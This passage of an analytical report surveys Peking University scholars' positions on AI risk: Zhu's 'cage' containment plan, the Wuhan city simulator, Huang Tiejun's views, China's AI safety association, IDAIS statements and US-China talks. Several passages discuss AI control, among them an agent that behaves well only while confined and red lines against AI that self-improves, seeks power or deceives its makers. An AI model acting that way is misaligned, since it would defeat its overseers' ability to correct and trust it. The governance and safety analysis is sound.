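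A company can profit from a true warning, so the argument about motives doesn't show how large the danger is. The argument also applies much better to some of the people who give such warnings than to others. Huang has no shares in Anthropic, and Zhu himself co-wrote the alignment survey, which treats such risks as serious, though he may have changed his mind since or never agreed with all of it.

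At a 2023 panel, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, asked Zhu how people could keep AGI in check. Zhu answered that developers should start with an agent in a "cage", with narrow abilities and a narrow range of values, and widen both as it proves safe, much as governments now let driverless cars onto particular roads. He thinks people could control such an agent better because they would have written its cognitive architecture explicitly and would understand how it works.

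This plan is reasonable if a system behaves the same way inside the cage and outside it. It doesn't cover an agent that behaves well because it is in the cage, which matters more for his kind of AI than for most because he wants agents that set their own goals. He is not known to have estimated how likely a catastrophe is, or how much evidence of safety would justify each loosening of the cage.

### Whose values? The Wuhan simulator

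Someone has to choose the values built into an AI, and Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET raise this worry about a project in Wuhan. Peking University led the creation of an AI institute there in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute has built a "large-scale social simulator", a program that fills a three-dimensional model of a city with artificial people, organizations and public services and lets them interact, so officials can try out a policy before adopting it.

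Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. He said it would let social scientists run and repeat experiments, and would help manage very large cities, including by "monitoring population flow". Guangming Online reports that by July 2026 the simulator was working from real city districts and anonymized data on millions of people. It was used in Wuhan's East Lake high-tech zone and on the shipping route through the Three Gorges, among other places, for purposes including easing traffic, giving early warning of risks and evaluating policies.

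The Georgetown researchers argue that developers put values into such systems partly to protect the Communist Party's priorities, and that these values shape what the AI explores, learns and produces. The AI would also learn from the people it helps to govern, so control and learning would reinforce each other. They find it hard to imagine an outcome consistent with Western freedom of choice and expression, and they expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it works. Zhu plays down any connection with the "city brain" systems behind China's urban surveillance.

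The evidence is stronger for one part of this concern than for the other. The developers' statements establish that the simulator is a tool of government. Zhu speaks of "social governance through early warning and analysis", and his colleague Wu Zhiqiang calls the system "value-driven". In these remarks, neither man identifies a Party doctrine written into the software. Hannas and colleagues infer that such doctrine is there from BIGAI's wider program and the reach of state ideology in China. Their inference is plausible, since Chinese developers have little freedom to build a public system on values the Party rejects. Their report is also partly a plea for the United States to track Chinese technology more closely.

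### Huang Tiejun: sharper spears, stronger shields

For more than a decade, Huang has written about machines that surpass people. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of Chinese-language sources, traces his views from 2015 to mid-2025. In a 2015 article, he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that surpasses the human brain. He hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people would merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic, writing that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen."

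In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper that traced the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" that nobody can control. They recommended understanding AI systems better, aligning and controlling them, and setting standards for how developers build and train them. Logogram finds the paper early and broadly sensible but muddled in its details. It offers evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

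Huang has since warned more plainly that AI is scary because it "learns pretty much everything under the sun" and runs thousands of times faster than people. He distinguishes sudden dangers, which alarm everyone at once as the first atomic bomb did, from slow ones like pollution from chemical fertilizer. He counts the flood of low-quality AI text among the slow ones. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, and much faster, and asked, "What will be left for us to do?"

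In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In a mid-2025 interview he still spoke well of the letter and credited it with delaying GPT-5, which Logogram considers implausible. But in the same interview he said that the right response to danger is to speed up defenses rather than slow AI down, and compared this to building stronger shields instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp.

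By 2026 Huang was talking mostly about the spear. In an interview with The Intellectual, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that researchers had found the path to AGI, "autoregression", and should now explore it fully. In autoregression, a model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token and adjusting itself whenever it is wrong. Zhu sees statistics without understanding, but Huang says that good prediction forces a model to absorb the relationships in its material. To predict what comes next in the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, it has to track characters and clues across dozens of chapters.

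BAAI has tried to extend this method beyond language. Its Emu3 model, described in Nature in February 2026, turns text, images and video into tokens and predicts them all in the same way. Huang says it performs about as well as specialized models, and that a version adapted for robots matched systems built for robots on a standard test. He also disputes that scaling is nearing its limit. He says that only language data has reached that point, and that scientific measurements could be used to train far larger models.

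He considers AGI "already realized to a certain extent", if the term means a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks as people do. If AGI requires self-awareness, he thinks whether it has been realized is at least an open question. This conflicts less with his 20-year forecast than it seems to, because the forecast was about machines that match people at everything and far outpace them.

The sharper conflict is with Huang's 2021 paper, which listed uninterpretable models as a source of danger and a better understanding of them as one of the remedies. In 2026 he said that understanding the principles should not be "a prerequisite", and that the priority is engineering and scaling. He pointed out that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature, and said that future researchers will uncover the science of AI.

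The example of the airplane supports the claim that people can build what they don't yet understand, but it gives little reason to think they can do so safely. Early aviators learned from crashes that killed a few people at a time. If a machine is more capable than its makers, its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct the design.

Huang's warnings can be consistent with his work, but only if safety measures keep pace with AI development. He has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in developing AI, but doubts that this is realistic. Logogram finds that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, though Yang's post there is a partial exception. China Securities Journal reported in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026) that AREX, one of the academy's new agents in June 2026, helps with every stage of research, from reading the literature to writing the paper.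 Such a tool could speed up all research, including safety research.

Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography and a guest at the same conference, proposed the opposite order of work. He said engineers should first specify exactly what a program must do, then write it, and then prove mathematically that it meets the specification, according to 智东西. He expected AI to become the tool that produces these proofs and predicted that machine intelligence would run the world by 2050.

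### The Berggruen center

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles, opened its research center with Peking University in 2018. Bing Song, a vice president of the institute with a background in law and banking, became the center's director, though it is unconfirmed whether she still holds the post in late 2026. The center awards fellowships to scholars in different fields. Yang held one in 2024–2025, but his Berggruen Institute profile doesn't describe what he worked on.

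The center's best-known work on AI is *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection edited by Song in which Chinese philosophers discuss AI from Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist perspectives. A common theme is that none of these traditions places humans at the center of the universe. On that view, another kind of intelligence is less of an affront, and people should examine their own conduct before asking how to make machines behave. A later collection, *Gongsheng Across Contexts* (2024), develops the idea of *gongsheng*, or "co-becoming", in which beings exist and change through their relations with one another.

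Zhu draws on some of the same traditions to argue for building a machine with a heart, which shows that engineers can't infer much from these traditions about what they should do. A modest view of humanity's place in the universe may make people calmer about powerful AI, but it doesn't make the AI easier to control.

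## What part does the university play in China's AI safety association and in international talks?

Peking University is a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but people from Tsinghua University do most of the association's public work. Peking University's contribution is easier to see outside the association, where Huang Tiejun and Yang Yaodong have signed international statements on extreme risks and the university's international relations scholars have proposed ways for China and the United States to manage the dangers of AI together.

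### How the association works

CnAISDA debuted publicly on February 11, 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. China had attended the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea, but it was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in November 2024. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), this was at least partly because China had no such institute. In Paris, Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, presented the association as China's equivalent of these institutes and said it would represent the country in talks with them. His own institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, published an account of the event, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

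The association's eight members are Peking University, Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, argue that a coalition spares the government from having to choose a single group. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently been bidding for the role. The association's Chinese name includes the word for "network" and puts development before safety, while the English name puts safety first, perhaps to suit foreign audiences.

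CnAISDA's main task is to talk to other countries. Britain's institute tests advanced models itself, and started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. That October, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reported little change and no sign that the association was set up to test models at home. Some of its members, including BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, do test models, both for content that the government dislikes and for dangerous abilities, such as advising users on how to make harmful chemicals.

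The association's stated aims are more ambitious. In a document it presented in Paris, it calls for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. Singer and colleagues think the people who built the association are sincerely worried about such risks, while the government probably supports it mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

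### Peking University's place in it

Peking University has belonged to the association from the start. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) names it among the institutions that jointly initiated CnAISDA. Evidence of more than this formal role is hard to find. The association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build it: Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, all of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organizers of the Paris event reported remarks by eight people, four from Tsinghua and none from Peking University, although some Peking University scholars attended.

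In February 2025 the association's website listed ten experts without giving their roles, according to DigiChina. AI Frontiers later identified six of the people on the site as Yao, Xue, Zeng, Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. None of the six works at Peking University, but the names of the others are unconfirmed, so the university may have someone on the list.

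BAAI, which Huang chairs, gives the university a less direct link. According to Singer and colleagues, the first sign that China might set up an institute came at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea in reply to the physicist Max Tegmark. They also mention comprehensive surveys of alignment as evidence of growing Chinese interest, and the survey Yang co-wrote fits that description. Neither link shows that Huang or Yang helped design the association. BAAI's membership could also make contact with Americans harder, because in March 2025 the United States put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers.

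The association has been most visible at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025 it hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, as the Beijing organization Concordia AI reported in its *Special Edition*. The association also reissued, with slight additions, the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek signed the original version but was missing from the new round.

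The association's latest known activity was a closed-door workshop for more than 70 people on July 18, 2026. Participants discussed how to evaluate advanced models and whether countries could recognize one another's safety standards. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating evaluations, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a model for grading safety capabilities. The subjects were more technical than those in Paris, though the association's members still did the testing work. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units. Peking University was not a co-host, and none of the named speakers came from there. This account comes from Tsinghua, which may have favored its own people but had no obvious reason to leave out a co-host.

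### A Beijing laboratory and the World Internet Conference

Peking University co-founded the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment, which has more than 50 researchers in fields from brain science to ethics. According to its *Laboratory Profile*, the laboratory wants to combine outside supervision of AI systems with alignment of their internal mechanisms. This combination is sensible because people will find it harder to supervise a system that understands more than they do. But the profile describes goals rather than results, and it is unclear how much of the work Peking University does.

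In July 2025, Yang was one of 12 invited experts in the World Internet Conference's AI safety program, which Zeng leads with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. In December 2025 the program produced a long report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, whose contributors include Yang and the philosopher Sebastian Sunday Grève, also of Peking University. The list of contributors includes people who only commented on the text. Neither man was in the writing group, which came mainly from Zeng's institutions, so the report is weak evidence of Yang's own opinions.

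According to the report, advanced AI could threaten human survival. It recommends that countries monitor the most capable models together and agree on rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms. Under its proposal, they could suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, and halt dangerous deployments in an emergency. These powers go far beyond CnAISDA's. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an emergency, and the report acknowledges that they still classify AI risks differently. The report also favors a system centered on the United Nations and criticizes export controls, which is close to China's official position.

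Another report, on the most advanced AI, was in preparation in 2026. More than 50 experts, including unnamed participants from Peking University, discussed its outline on March 20, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The organizers planned to release it at their 2026 summit in Wuzhen, but its publication is unconfirmed.

### The statements Huang and Yang signed

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), leading scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and sign a joint statement on extreme risks. Yao founded the series in 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, and the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

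| Meeting | Signatories from Peking University | What the statement asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None known | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Huang Tiejun, Yang Yaodong | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
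| Venice, September 2024 | Yang Yaodong | International emergency agreements, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Unconfirmed | Compulsory safety testing, global red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

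*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names Huang among the scientists at the Beijing meeting. The statement he and Yang signed there says AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as Silicon UK reported. The Venice text, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds that nobody has yet developed the science needed to control such systems. Signing is better evidence of Yang's own concern than co-writing the alignment survey, but neither the statements nor the survey estimates the odds of catastrophe.

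The Beijing red line on self-improvement applies only when a system acts without explicit human approval and assistance. A company could therefore let AI do much of its research without breaking the rule, as long as someone approved the work. This makes the rule easier for the head of an academy that builds advanced models to sign, but also weaker than it first appears.

The London statement focuses on more immediate dangers. It predicts that within a year, people with little technical skill will have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It treats this as a warning that similar dangers could follow in biology and that people could later lose control of AI itself.

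### Qi Haotian on military AI

Qi Haotian, of the School of International Studies, researches how armed forces use AI. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, published on June 12, Qi (2026) assumes that China and the United States will keep competing and asks how they can prevent the competition from causing a war that neither wants.

Each country believes AI will help decide the future balance of military power and responds to the other's new weapons by spending more. In a classic security dilemma, two states that only want to be safe frighten each other into arming. Qi thinks that the present case is worse because both states also hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favor, and that they could "win the race but lose security."

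In his account, the danger grows with the scale on which armed forces use AI. On the battlefield, AI speeds up drones, intelligence and strikes, and an accident may stay local but could spread. Across a theater of war, AI can combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders direct their forces, but events may then move faster than the commanders can control.

The stakes are highest at the strategic level, where AI could help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. Deterrence depends on both sides being able to strike back after an attack, so a weaker state that doubted its weapons would survive might be tempted to use them early. Leaders might also rely on AI advice that is biased or based on faked information.

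Qi adds that AI enters strategic decisions at many points in a large system of people and machines, so it isn't enough for a human to make the final launch decision. Presidents Biden and Xi said in November 2024 (Qi's article says December) that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A president could follow that principle and still order a launch because an AI system had raised a false alarm.

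Qi sees room for cooperation because both governments already accept some limits on military AI. A US Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and China has said in position papers that military AI should stay under human control. He also thinks the two countries might one day share some of their testing methods.

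Qi's most concrete proposal is a crisis channel, modeled on the hotlines between Washington and Moscow, used only to find out whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. Officials would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when it happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, and what they were doing to contain it, and would leave the question of blame for later. He also wants the two countries to support minimal international rules through the United Nations or the five permanent members of its Security Council, and to give unofficial talks between experts, known as Track II dialogues, more influence on military decisions.

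The narrow channel is the most realistic of these ideas, since neither side would have to give up a weapon. But a state would have to admit in a crisis that one of its systems had failed, and its rival would have to believe it. An attacker could also pass off a deliberate strike as a malfunction. Qi acknowledges that recognizing a shared danger won't be enough to stop the cycle of suspicion. He is more confident about Track II dialogues, which he says have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example.

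### The guardrails project

Two of Qi's colleagues at the university's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU), Jia Qingguo and Wang Dong, work on AI rules more generally. On January 23, 2026, they launched the project "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails", which Zhang (2026) describes in *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing*. The researchers plan to compare existing safeguards, identify where countries agree and differ, and propose ways to adopt a common set. Jia said at the launch that failing to manage AI's risks could end in "a disaster unparalleled in history." Wang said that countries still disagree about how to assess the risks and where to set limits.

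The project's partner is the venture capital firm Qiming Venture Partners, according to the Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding's *Peking University iGCU and Qiming Venture Partners Launch Research Project* (2026). Wang presented the project's progress at a review on June 6, the institute reported in *Building Artificial Intelligence Guardrails* (2026). It is unclear whether the researchers have published their plan.

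In a January 2026 China Daily opinion piece, Wang and Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University argued that the solution "is not to slow innovation, but to govern it more intelligently." This argument is easier to reconcile with funding from technology investors than with Jia Qingguo's warning. If the worst outcome is an unprecedented disaster, good governance will sometimes mean delaying or stopping a project.

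The World Internet Conference's report cites an article about the threat that AI-generated content poses to elections, published on the website of Yu Tiejun's institute, IISS. Whether Yu himself has written about AI is unconfirmed.

### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

China and the United States held official talks on AI risk in May 2024 and then none for two years. During President Trump's visit in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim is closer to the IDAIS London statement than to Qi's concerns. The Next Web reported that the governments had discussed autonomous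 weapons only in outline. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* counts AI among the important issues that received only "a light touch".

After another summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel most closely matches what Qi proposed in June. It is unclear whether the channel covers military systems or what information the two countries would exchange.

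Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. If it holds, it extends the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. But a person could count as "involved" by approving a machine's list of targets in a few seconds, and the agreement doesn't solve the problem of the false alarm.

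At a UN arms conference in Geneva on November 21, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them. They left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). But mistrust between Beijing and Washington is growing, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which also sees both governments increasingly treating AI safety as a strategic issue.

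The overlap with Qi's proposals is weak evidence that he influenced the talks, because other Chinese scholars had made similar suggestions before him. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting and crisis communication. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to bring other nuclear powers into the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese opinion around the May summit quotes all three and includes nobody from Peking University.
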